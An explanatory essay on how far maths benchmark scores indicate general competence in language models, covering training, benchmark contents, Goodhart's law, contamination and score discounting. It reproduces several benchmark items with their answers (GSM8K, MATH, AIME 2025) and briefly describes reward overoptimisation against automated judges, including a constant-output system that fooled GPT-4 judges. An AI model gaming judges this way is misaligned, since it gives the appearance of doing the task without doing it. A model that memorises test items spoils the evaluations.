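# What maths and reasoning benchmark scores show about the general competence of language models

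## Benchmarks, training and Goodhart's law

A language model is a computer program that produces text one fragment at a time by estimating which fragment is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Many of the best-known benchmarks consist of maths problems, and as of late 2026 the strongest models score near the maximum on most of these.

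People often read maths and reasoning benchmark scores as a sign of general competence, meaning the ability to do well on many kinds of task, including ones the model wasn't specially prepared for. Whether they are right depends partly on what the tests contain and partly on what developers did to score well on them.

### How developers train a language model

Training starts with pretraining. The developer runs a very large quantity of text through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) more accurately. As Fodor (2025) points out in *Line Goes Up?*, a critique of benchmarks, the model processes maths and computer code as strings of tokens, just as it does prose. A pretrained model has been trained on a great deal of mathematics, but it tends to continue text and answers questions unreliably.

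In supervised fine-tuning, the next stage, the model imitates worked solutions. The written-out steps matter a good deal. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI found that a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of school word problems when it learned to write a full solution first, and 5.2% when it learned to give only the answer.

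In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model gets no solution to imitate. It attempts a question, a program compares its final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, sets out the procedure. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt earned a reward, r, for a correct final answer and for laying the answer out in the required form. The algorithm then worked out each attempt's "advantage":

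A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training made attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose all 16 attempts have the right form, four of them are correct, and a correct answer earns one point. The four correct attempts then have an advantage of about +1.73 and the twelve wrong ones about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A developer therefore wants a large supply of questions that the model solves only some of the time.

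DeepSeek first applied this method to a pretrained model without any supervised fine-tuning. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It remained limited at writing and at answering open-domain questions, which DeepSeek attributed to the narrow focus of the training. For its main released model, the company added supervised fine-tuning on both reasoning and other material, then another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. Other developers arrange the stages differently. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, describes three phases of training before fine-tuning, and a stage of training on preferences between answers before reinforcement learning.

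Maths suits reinforcement learning because answers are easy to mark and the marking is hard to game. A simple rule can compare the model's final number with the answer key. An essay needs a judge, and if the judge is another neural network, the model can learn to score well without writing better essays. DeepSeek therefore did not use neural judges for its reasoning tasks. In its final round of training, it used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to this problem. For proofs, developers can use a program such as Lean, which checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language.

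The same property makes maths attractive for testing. Epoch AI, a research group that runs several benchmarks, says in its overview *AI in math* that few domains test AI reasoning as clearly, because programs can verify the answers. Models are therefore often trained and tested on the same kind of question, one with a single correct answer that a program can mark.

### What the main tests contain

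GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school word problems that human writers composed for Cobbe and colleagues. Each takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve all of them. In one problem that Cobbe and colleagues chose as an illustration, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six. Three people drink three cans each, two drink four each and one drinks five. The party drinks 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 of the 36 cans, so 14 are left. The printed solution mistakenly adds another 3 to the cans drunk and gives 11, so a model that correctly answers 14 is marked wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of their problems contained serious errors.

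*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a harder benchmark, MATH, with 12,500 problems from American high school competitions, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. One problem asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. He can choose two yellows or any of six pairs of different colours, so the answer is 7. The first language models tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. On a sample of 20 problems, with an hour and no calculator, a student who disliked mathematics scored 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

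AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for people that AI developers also use to test models. Its organiser, the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), invites at least the top 2.5% of entrants from one earlier contest and the top 5% from another. They have three hours to answer 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. *DoubtLess* (2026), a study of how to shorten models' reasoning, reproduces the first question of one 2025 exam with a model's solution. The task is to find the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written "17" divides the number written "97". In base b the two numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 equals 9(b + 7) − 56, the first divides the second only when b + 7 divides 56. That leaves b = 21 and b = 49, which add up to 70.

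FrontierMath problems go up to research level. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the current version as having 338 problems by expert mathematicians. Tiers 1 to 3, which start at undergraduate level, contain 295 of them, and Tier 4, the hardest, contains 43. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch's earlier description of Tier 4 problems as short research projects, some of which AI might not solve for decades.

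In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the mathematical physicist Yang-Hui He, who helped to write Tier 4, reprints a public sample problem by the number theorist Ken Ono. It starts from two functions, an infinite sum and an infinite product. The solver has to find a pair of primes that meet a list of conditions, take the limit of a combination of the functions at a point that depends on those primes, and put the result through a further formula. The answer is an integer of about seventy digits. Yang-Hui He thinks most mathematicians who don't work in that area could not make sense of the question.

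The answer is a long number because a program can check an integer at once, whereas checking a research-level proof takes an expert's time. This made a benchmark of hundreds of problems practical. Fodor objects that marking only the answer leaves the reasoning unexamined, so a model might reach it by some elaborate shortcut. Cobbe and colleagues did see models reach correct answers to school problems through faulty steps. An answer of seventy digits rules out a lucky guess, but a model could still find it by a shortcut.

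### Scores, ceilings and held-back questions

The usual score on all these tests is accuracy, the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. Each question on a 15-question AIME paper is worth 6.7 percentage points, so a small gap between two models on a single paper is weak evidence that one is better.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for its September 2026 model, lists six models from three companies that score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The real maximum can be below 100% because answer keys contain mistakes. Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath's problems in June 2026, so scores from before and after the change come from rather different tests.

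Benchmark builders commonly divide their questions into a training set, which developers may use to teach the model, and a test set, which they should keep out of training. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems, and MATH has 7,500 and 5,000. The division only helps if the two sets differ enough, because a test question that repeats a training question with new names and numbers mostly rewards familiarity. Cobbe and colleagues therefore tried to make each GSM8K problem distinct. Both test sets are public, so copies can end up in the web text that developers use for pretraining, a problem known as contamination. AIME has no official training set, but developers can use decades of past papers as one, and MATH includes many of their questions. Epoch AI has published only twelve FrontierMath problems and evaluates models on the rest. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark,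 has exclusive access to a subset of it.

### Goodhart's law

Even if the test questions are kept secret, developers can still target the kind of question being used. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, described the general problem in 1975 when writing about British monetary policy. Economists had found a stable statistical relationship between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates, but it broke down after the authorities tried to use it to steer the economy. Goodhart concluded that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

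The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics in the 1970s. He argued that the more officials use an indicator to make decisions, the more people will distort both the indicator and the activity it is meant to measure. One of his examples was school tests, which can be a fair guide to achievement under ordinary teaching but become a poor one when teachers teach to the test. The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from a 1997 essay by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities.

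IQ tests are an example from outside AI. Fodor reports that people who practise or receive coaching on parts of an IQ test score higher on those parts, but their scores then predict less about how they will do on other tasks.

Fodor thinks language models are more exposed to Goodhart's law than people are, since a developer can fit a model's design and training data to a particular test far more thoroughly than a tutor can coach a pupil. Developers also have an incentive to do this, because record scores bring publications and press attention. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is an almost literal case of the law, because it trains models to increase the share of correct final answers, which is also what the benchmark measures.

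In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their fine-tuning results on GSM8K and estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters, tens of thousands of times more than the largest they used, to solve 80% of the test. *TinyGSM* (2023) reported passing 80% with small models, mainly by training on a large collection of machine-written problems in the style of GSM8K. This training took a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 44.6% to 68.2%, and a second model that picked out the best of several solutions raised the score above 80%. In 2021 a score of 80% would have suggested a huge and probably very capable system, but by the end of 2023 a small one trained on suitable problems could reach it. The small model may well have become better at arithmetic in general, but the GSM8K score alone cannot settle that.

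Goodhart's law gives a reason to expect scores and ability to diverge when there is pressure to raise scores. It cannot establish how far they have diverged for a given model and test, which requires measurement.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies it to language models by separating what a benchmark is meant to measure from the task and the scoring. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is to answer school word problems, and an answer is marked correct if it exactly matches the key. The choice of task or scoring can make the score depend on irrelevant factors or miss important parts of the ability.

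AIME contestants work without calculators, so the question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues warn that a good AIME score would not predict how a model handles large numbers. This gap matters less now that models routinely use other programs for calculations, but every exam written for people involves choices of this kind. Bean and colleagues also had 29 experts review 445 articles introducing benchmarks, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the test measured what it was meant to.

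### A score of 97%

OpenAI's launch announcement reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 unpublished problems. Models scored about 2% on FrontierMath when it was released in late 2024. When the best Tier 4 scores were around 90%, Yang-Hui He concluded that AI could solve a well-defined research problem in any branch of mathematics nine times out of ten. His conclusion goes beyond the test because it extends results on a few dozen problems with numerical answers to mathematical research in general.

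The other scores in the announcement make it harder to infer general competence from a high maths score. GPT-6 Astra gets 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many academic subjects, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks. These low scores could just mean that the tests are harder, so a change in the ranking of models is more informative. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 trails Astra on FrontierMath, with 87.8%, but beats it on Humanity's Last Exam, with 65.0%. Barry and Lee (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found a similar reversal on Epoch AI's combined indices. Astra set a record of 170 for maths, but scored 164 for software engineering against 167 for Fable 5.1. The gap in software is small, and both models are strong. Still, someone who needs a model to audit a company's accounts or plan an experiment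 has the 97.6% maths score but no score for accounting.

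## Stating the claim and the argument against it

Two people can look at the same maths score and disagree because they have different claims in mind. Someone who sees a high score may conclude that the model can handle:

1. these questions
2. fresh questions of the same kind
3. unfamiliar mathematics
4. other reasoning tasks with checkable answers
5. open-ended work

If a model gets 14 of the 15 questions right on an AIME paper, claim 1 is only that it got that score. Claim 2 is that the model would do about as well on next year's paper. Claim 3 extends to problems unlike those in past papers, where the solver has to work out which method to use. Claim 4 covers logic puzzles, programming tasks and science questions, which a program can still mark. Claim 5 covers work with no answer key, such as planning an experiment or auditing a company.

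The list runs from the claim closest to the test to the furthest from it. A later claim can be true when an earlier one is false, since a model could write good programs and still be poor at unfamiliar mathematics. General competence requires at least claims 4 and 5.

### From weak claims to strong ones

A model's score on a public test can fail to predict how well it will do on new questions. Readers commonly assume that it does predict this, which is the step from claim 1 to claim 2. Fodor's example is SciEval, a science benchmark that generates some of its questions anew. GPT-4 got 65% of the physics questions right in the fixed, public part and 26% in the generated part. Fodor attributes the drop to contamination, although the generated questions may also have been harder.

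FrontierMath makes claim 3 directly, stating that its problems "demand deep theoretical understanding, creative insight, and specialized expertise". Fodor replies that this may well be true for people, but that nobody had shown it was true for models.

The press makes the same kind of leap. In a 2024 article on Stanford University's annual AI Index, the World Economic Forum inferred that models had overtaken people at various cognitive tasks because they had outscored people on benchmarks for those tasks. This goes from test results to claim 4. Fodor objects that the inference works only if the benchmarks represent the tasks fairly.

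One example of a jump to claim 5 is the use of RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning assignments that its developers presented as a test of whether models could serve as AI researchers. Fodor points out that the assignments are small, clearly defined and separate from one another, which is rarely true of research. Models could also submit trial solutions and see their scores, so they improved their results by trying many slight variations.

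### The argument from Goodhart's law

The argument against the stronger claims has three premises, and each threatens different claims.

The first premise is that test questions share templates. A template is the structure that stays the same when a question's names, numbers and story change. The problem about Tina's soda asks how many items remain after several groups of people take different amounts, and it could just as easily be set in a bakery. If most of a test's questions repeat templates in this way, a model that has mastered the templates will also do well on new questions that use them. The premise therefore supports claim 2. It weakens the case for claim 3 and the claims beyond it, because success with familiar structures is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. Tests differ in how much they reuse templates, so this premise needs checking for each test.

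The argument also assumes that models train on many questions similar to those in the tests. Reinforcement learning needs a large supply of them, and *TinyGSM* showed how much a small model can gain from machine-written ones. Fodor cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on the training portions of some language benchmarks doubled models' performance on them. Fine-tuning on some benchmarks also lowered scores on others, so the gain was partly specific to the test. If the training data contain the test questions themselves, even claim 2 is in doubt. If they contain only similar questions, claim 2 can still be true, but the score is no longer evidence of how the model handles something new, and claims 3 to 5 lose support.

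The remaining premise is that developers select for the score. They compare many versions of a model and many mixtures of training data, and keep what does well on the benchmarks. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that this can happen inadvertently when a team wants its evaluation results to look great at launch and takes inspiration from the tests in deciding what reinforcement learning would help. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, liked the idea that the researchers are really the ones gaming the reward. Fodor adds that a test can influence a model even if none of its questions enter the training data, because developers may use the test results to choose the model's settings.

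Selection mainly threatens claims 4 and 5. The usual support for them is that people who are good at maths tend to be good at other intellectual work, and that models that score well in maths have often scored well elsewhere. Goodhart expected correlations of this kind to collapse under pressure.

A score can therefore rise without general competence rising. The argument does not affect claim 1, because a model that answered 14 questions correctly did so regardless of how it was trained.

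### Four kinds of failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a measure can break its connection with the goal, all of which occur in benchmarks.

A regressional failure happens because every measure contains some noise, so whoever picks the highest value tends to pick one that is high partly by luck. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each with an independent 80% chance of solving any AIME question. All 20 are equally good and should average 12 out of 15, but the best result among them will be about 14.5 on average. If the developer publishes only that result, the reported score will be about 97%, and the same version will probably fall back to around 80% on a new exam. In general, the top scorer is still the best choice, even though its score is too high. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*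 (2017), describes regressional failure as the most benign of the four failures and the hardest to avoid.

An extremal failure happens when selection pushes the measure into a range where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limit. On a benchmark with mistakes in its answer key, accuracy and ability rise together over most of the range. At the very top, a higher score may not reflect greater ability, because a model can only reach 100% by also giving the mistaken answers, which it has most likely memorised.

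Giving a test to a population it wasn't made for can have a similar effect. OpenAI's o3 model scored 136 on the Mensa Norway IQ test. In *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault consider this score comically inflated. They argue that IQ tests depend heavily on knowledge and processing speed. Those two traits are a passable guide to reasoning ability in people, but models have far more of both.

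In a causal failure, someone raises the score by changing something that affects the score but not the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills, after which their results on two tests agree less closely. For a language model, the equivalent is practice with the answer format. Fodor reports that Llama 3's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, fell by about 25 percentage points when researchers asked for the answers in a slightly different way. A developer could recover those points by training the model on the expected format, without improving its knowledge of the subjects.

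Scores from automated judges of written answers can also rise without the answers improving. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers a case where informative answers tend to be longer. A judge may then learn to reward length, and selecting the answers it scores highest produces longer answers that are no better.

An adversarial failure requires a second party with different aims. A buyer uses the score to find a capable model, while the developer wants the sale and can try to raise the score directly. Fodor describes an extreme case in which researchers built a "model" that gave the same output to every instruction, formatted to confuse automated judges. It fooled even advanced judges such as GPT-4 about 80% of the time. Here claim 1 fails too, because the model never did the task. Maths tests with a single correct answer are much harder to fool this way, though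 a developer could still train on leaked questions.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that Goodhart's original law doesn't seem to have been about regressional failures. The second objection is historically fair, but the distinction matters in practice because the noise that causes regressional failures is much easier to correct for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends simply using Bayes' rule to work out the expected ability given the score. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because they involve a sharp change in behaviour.

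### How much to discount a score

A simple model shows how the correction works. Let S be a model's score, G its general ability, and P its test-specific preparation, meaning training that raises the score on this test more than it raises the ability the test stands for:

S = G + P

All three are distances from the average model, so a score of 3 is well above average and has nothing to do with 3%. The unit is the standard deviation of general ability, which makes the variance of G equal to 1. The variance of P is v, a measure of how much models differ in preparation. Suppose for now that G and P both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and are independent of each other. The expected ability of a model with score s is then its score multiplied by the covariance of G and S and divided by the variance of S. The covariance is 1 and the variance is 1 + v, so:

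expected G = s / (1 + v)

If v = 0.25, a score of 3 implies an expected ability of 2.4. If v = 1, so that models differ as much in preparation as in ability, the same score implies an expected ability of 1.5. The estimate also becomes less certain, as its standard deviation rises from 0.45 to 0.71.

A discounted score is still useful. An ability of 1.5 would put the model ahead of about 93% of the others. Scores also still help to compare models, though with less confidence. If one model scores 3 and another scores 2, the first has the greater general ability with a probability of about 90% when v = 0.25 and 69% when v = 1.

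The size of the gap is harder to interpret than its direction. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* notes that a gain of 10 points can represent much more progress in one part of the scale than in another, because a benchmark may include many tasks of about the same difficulty.

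Suppose every developer prepares harder, adding 1 to P. All scores rise by 1 and the ranking stays the same. Anyone estimating ability now has to subtract 1 from each score first, so a score of 3 implies an ability of (3 − 1)/1.25 = 1.6 when v = 0.25, and 1 when v = 1. A reader who compares the new scores with last year's without knowing about the extra preparation will wrongly conclude that ability has improved.

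Preparation and ability are probably not independent in practice. The richest developers may have both the most capable models and the most practice questions, which would make the correlation between P and G positive. It would be negative if developers of weaker models prepared harder in order to catch up. With a correlation of r, the formula becomes:

expected G = s × (1 + r√v) / (1 + v + 2r√v)

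For a score of 3, this gives:

| Variance of preparation (v) | r = −0.5 | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

A positive correlation makes a high score a better sign of high ability, because the able models are also the well-prepared ones. But it also spreads the scores out, so a score of 3 is less exceptional. The first effect is larger when v is above 1, and the second when v is below 1. In the bottom left cell, weaker models have received so much extra preparation that the score carries no information about ability. If the correlation were even more negative, a higher score would indicate lower ability.

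The bell curve is also an important assumption. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied how well the score tracks the goal among the top scorers in the same model. If the noise is normally distributed, the correlation between score and goal shrinks towards zero extremely slowly as the selection narrows. If the noise has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, the correlation can turn negative. Their rough rule for heavy-tailed noise is that choosing more narrowly than the top 14% can do harm, even when the measure has an overall correlation of 0.99 with the goal.

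A few heavily prepared models are enough to make a higher score imply lower ability. Suppose v = 0.25 for 99 models out of 100, and the other model trained on the test questions, which adds 4 to its score. A score of 3 then implies an expected ability of about 1.8, but a score of 5 implies only about 0.8, because almost every model that scores 5 trained on the test. A surprisingly high score is therefore a reason to look into how the developer prepared the model.

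These formulas require an estimate of v, and one way to get it is to use a second test. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests choosing with one measure and estimating the true value with another whose errors are independent. If two tests measure the same ability and models' preparation for one is unrelated to their preparation for the other, the correlation between the scores is 1/(1 + v). A correlation of 0.8 would mean v = 0.25, and 0.5 would mean v = 1. If developers prepared for both tests in the same way, however, that would also raise the correlation, and the estimate of v would be too low.

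### Fodor, Chollet and the reply from breadth

Fodor concludes that benchmark scores are highly unsuitable for measuring competence that carries over to other tasks. Besides Goodhart's law, he relies on the history of AI. Playing chess and proving theorems require intelligence in people, yet programs with no general abilities have done both, so a task can require intelligence in people without being a test of it in machines. He also points to GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. Experts did four times as well as non-experts on its hardest questions and only twice as well on the easier ones, while models scored about the same on both. This suggests to Fodor that models were answering in a different way from people, perhaps with superficial rules of thumb.

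The argument is strongest as a demand for evidence. Few benchmark builders had shown that high scores went with good performance on real tasks, and most of the 19 benchmark users in an interview study that Fodor cites doubted this link. But this leaves v unknown, and it could be small. A model may also answer science questions in an unfamiliar way and still be good at science. The paper dates from February 2025, and much of its evidence of fragile reasoning comes from GPT-4, Llama 3 and older models, so that evidence can't settle how robust the models of late 2026 are.

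François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, made a deeper objection in 2019. He distinguished skill, which is how well a system does a particular task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills given its prior knowledge and experience. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, explains that developers can use unlimited training data to raise a system's skill, which masks how well it generalises. By Chollet's definition, a model that needed a thousand practice problems to reach a given AIME score is more intelligent than an otherwise similar model that needed ten million, but their scores are the same.

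*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. How much practice a model has had hardly matters for some purposes, such as when a company needs a familiar kind of problem solved. It does matter for claims 3 to 5, where the model may face tasks that nobody has prepared it for.

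One reader of the paper countered Fodor by pointing out that Chollet, who had long been sceptical of language models, called o3's result on ARC-AGI a genuine breakthrough and described the model as able to adapt to tasks it had never encountered. Fodor discounted the result partly because o3 had trained on the public puzzles. The reader replied that the puzzles are designed to resist memorisation, so seeing the solutions to old ones shouldn't help much with new ones. The reader also asked why o3 would gain so much from extra computing time if its written reasoning were mostly rationalisation after the fact. Fodor accepted that this was an open question, but held that nobody had validated ARC-AGI as a measure of general reasoning. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault object more specifically that the puzzles depend on human-like perception and sometimes on knowing conventions such as how to read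 a legend.

A co-author of an essay on rapid AI progress, which Fodor had criticised, also responded. He expected the best models to do well on the large majority of tasks in a long, varied list of cognitive tasks written by someone who didn't know what language models are good at. But he agreed that benchmark results don't necessarily carry over to real work, where models were unreliable on long tasks and lacked the unwritten knowledge of experienced practitioners. In effect he accepted something close to claim 4 and doubted claim 5.

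This suggests a more general reply to the Goodhart argument, which is that a model prepared for enough different tests may simply become generally competent. People also become competent by practising many particular things. If, in the numerical model, v = 1 on each of ten tests and the preparation for each is independent, luck and special practice largely cancel out in the average. An average score of 3 then implies an expected ability of 3/1.1, or about 2.7, compared with 1.5 for the same score on a single test.

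The weak point of the reply is that it assumes independence. Benchmarks tend to share features such as a clearly stated question, all the necessary information and an answer that a program can mark. Training a model to exploit those features raises its scores on all the benchmarks at once. If half the variance in preparation is shared in this way, an average of 3 over ten tests implies an ability of only about 1.9, and more tests of the same sort can never raise the estimate above 2. Good results on many varied benchmarks are much better evidence for claim 4 than for claim 5, because open-ended work lacks these shared features.

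## Checking how predictable the questions are

Psychologists and mathematics educators studied repeated templates in school problems long before language models existed, and most of their methods also work on benchmarks.

### Templates in school algebra

In 1981 the psychologist Richard Mayer collected about 1,100 story problems from algebra textbooks. He grouped problems that share a basic formula into families, then divided each family into templates, in which the problems also share the same arrangement of known and unknown quantities. For example, a problem about two trains approaching each other and a problem about one train overtaking another both belong to the motion family, because they use distance = speed × time. They have different templates because the solver adds the trains' speeds in the first case and subtracts them in the second. Mayer also found that students who tried to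 recall a rare type of problem often remembered it as a common one.

Textbooks give pupils little reason to expect unusual problems. *Effects of two types of numerical problems on the emotions experienced* cites a comparison by Zhu and Fan in which routine, traditional and closed problems made up at least 93% of the problems in both American and Chinese textbooks.

Experienced solvers learn these regularities. In 1977 Hinsley, Hayes and Simon ran five experiments on how people sort algebra problems. Blessing (1992) recounts in *How Content Affects the Categorization and Problem Solving of Algebra Word Problems* that some participants could name the type of problem and give the gist of the rest after hearing only an opening phrase about a riverboat steamer.

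All the problems in that sorting study had the usual story for their type. Blessing and Ross (1994) therefore separated the story from the structure in *Problem Content Affects the Categorization and Solutions of Problems*. They wrote three versions of each of 12 problems, changing the story but not the solution. One version had a typical story, such as cars on a road for a motion problem. Another had a neutral story, and the third had a story typical of a different type, such as a motion problem written as if it were about interest. Twelve graduates of a specialist maths and science school read the problems one phrase at a time until they could tell the type of each problem and what the question would be. On average they needed 29% of the text when the story was typical, 55% when it was neutral and 79% when it was misleading.

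Blessing and Ross then gave 24 other graduates of the school three minutes to solve each problem. They earned 73% of the marks with typical stories, 77% with neutral ones and 64% with misleading ones. Another 16 people worked on versions padded with irrelevant information. Typical stories did help this group, who earned 66% of the marks with them and 58% with neutral ones, apparently because people who recognised the type of problem knew what to ignore.

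Recognising templates is therefore part of being good at maths, and a model that does it isn't necessarily cheating. The people misled by a story still got most of the marks. But a test with only typical stories can't show how a solver copes when the story suggests the wrong method.

Pupils' accuracy in bare arithmetic can also depend on how common a type of problem is. In 2013 Siegler and Pyke found that American pupils in the sixth and eighth grades solved 58% of fraction multiplications with different denominators but only 37% of those with equal denominators, although the procedure is the same. Later studies by Braithwaite, Tian and their colleagues found that textbooks include some types of fraction and decimal problem more often than others, and that pupils are more accurate on the common types.

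### The age of the captain

School problems follow conventions as well as templates. *Quel est l'âge du capitaine?* (1979), an article by IREM de Grenoble, a French institute for research on maths teaching, describes a problem that a member of the institute gave to 97 pupils aged about seven to nine. There are 26 sheep and 10 goats on a boat, and the pupils have to say how old the captain is. Seventy-six of them used those numbers to produce an age. *Le problème de l'âge du capitaine* (Vlassis and Demonty, 2015) reports a repeat with 96 pupils, 79% of whom answered 36.

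These pupils may have known that the answer was absurd. Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, suggest that children come to believe a maths problem needn't make sense and give the number they think the teacher wants. Children could reasonably conclude this from a textbook in which every problem can be solved using only the numbers on the page.

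In other problems, the mistake is harder to notice. Steve buys four 2.5-metre planks and wants to cut them into 1-metre planks. Dividing the total length by 1 gives ten, but each plank yields only two, so the right answer is eight. If he had four 2.5-litre containers of water and wanted to fill 1-litre bottles, ten would be correct. Mathematics educators call a problem "standard" if it can be solved by straightforward arithmetic with the given numbers, and "problematic" if the solver also has to think about the situation.

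### The problems that researchers give to language models

Early test collections were very predictable. SVAMP, a benchmark from 2021, grew out of an analysis of two older collections of arithmetic problems, MAWPS and ASDiv. Given only the story from each problem, without the question, AI systems of the time still answered between 60% and 80% of the problems correctly. Picking one of the four operations at random would be right about a quarter of the time for a story with two numbers, so the stories alone were usually enough to predict the answer. For example, a story in which a girl gives away some of her apples nearly always ends by asking how many she has left.

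GSM8K was designed to improve on earlier benchmarks, with more varied language and longer solutions. Without special prompting, OpenAI's GPT-3 solved 66% of SVAMP but only 16% of GSM8K. According to Strohmaier and colleagues, the added difficulty came mostly from the number of steps, and the problems were still standard.

Researchers reviewed 213 studies, published up to the end of 2024, that tested language models on word problems. GSM8K appeared in 146 of them and SVAMP in 64. The researchers then examined 100 random GSM8K problems and found that 95 were standard, two needed some real-world knowledge, and three had a strange but harmless story, such as one about unicorns in the Scottish Highlands. All 100 could be answered, so a high GSM8K score is almost no evidence about whether a model notices when a question makes no sense. The count doesn't show that GSM8K has only a few templates,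 because the 95 standard problems could all have different structures.

Nine of the 100 problems sampled from SVAMP left out information needed to solve them or described an impossible situation. The answer key still lists a number for each, so a model that correctly refuses to answer loses marks.

Strohmaier and colleagues also tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, on 287 problems. They sent each problem five times and marked the answers by hand. The reasoning model o3 solved every standard problem on every attempt. These included problems from PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds, where pupils solved them 41% of the time on average. The team also wrote 20 new problems with the same mathematics in different settings, in case the models had memorised the published ones, and o3 made no mistakes on those either. This is good evidence for claim 2, that a model can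 answer fresh questions of the same kind.

The models did worse on 39 classic problems from research on children's sense-making, most of which were problematic. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave acceptable answers 51% of the time, while o3 and GPT-5 did so about 80% of the time. When a problem had no sensible answer, o3 still worked it out as an ordinary sum in 29% of cases. The models usually refused to guess the captain's age, but this famous problem may well have been in their training data.

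Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that language models don't make sense of word problems at all. That seems too strong for models that handled four fifths of the trick problems. The models were told only that they were solving a mathematical word problem, which encourages them to produce a number, much as a classroom encourages pupils to. The team expects that different prompting or training would help, and thinks the models probably still do better on these problems than pupils. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the error rates are out of date. The finding about GSM8K's contents doesn't age in the same way, because the questions haven't changed.

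### What happened when schools changed their tests

The closest human precedent for a benchmark under pressure is score inflation, where test scores rise more than the learning they are supposed to reflect. In 1991 Daniel Koretz and colleagues reported on an American school district that had replaced one commercial achievement test with another. Third graders' average maths score fell by about half a school year in the first year of the new test, then returned to roughly the old level within four years. The researchers then gave the old test to a random sample of classes. The pupils in these classes scored about half a school year lower than pupils had when it was the official test.

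The first drop could have happened because the format was unfamiliar or the new test was harder. The return to the old test makes it much less plausible that these explain the whole drop. Pupils had become better at whichever test their school was using, and a good part of the improvement was specific to that test.

In 2014, Jennifer Jennings and Jonathan Bearak linked this more directly to predictability by examining the maths and English tests of three American states question by question. A small number of the skills in each state's curriculum accounted for a large share of the marks, and the tests consistently left others out. Pupils did better on questions about skills that had carried more of the marks in previous years, which suggests that teachers had concentrated on them. Frequently tested skills may also be easier or more important, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that teachers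 did this.

*Learned helplessness about "teaching to the test"*, a forum post, gives an invented example of a predictable test. A school teaches the multiplication table up to 10 × 10, but the questions on the official test are always 5 × 5 and 7 × 8, so teachers can get perfect results by drilling those two facts. If the questions are instead picked at random from all 100 products, the best preparation is to teach the whole table.

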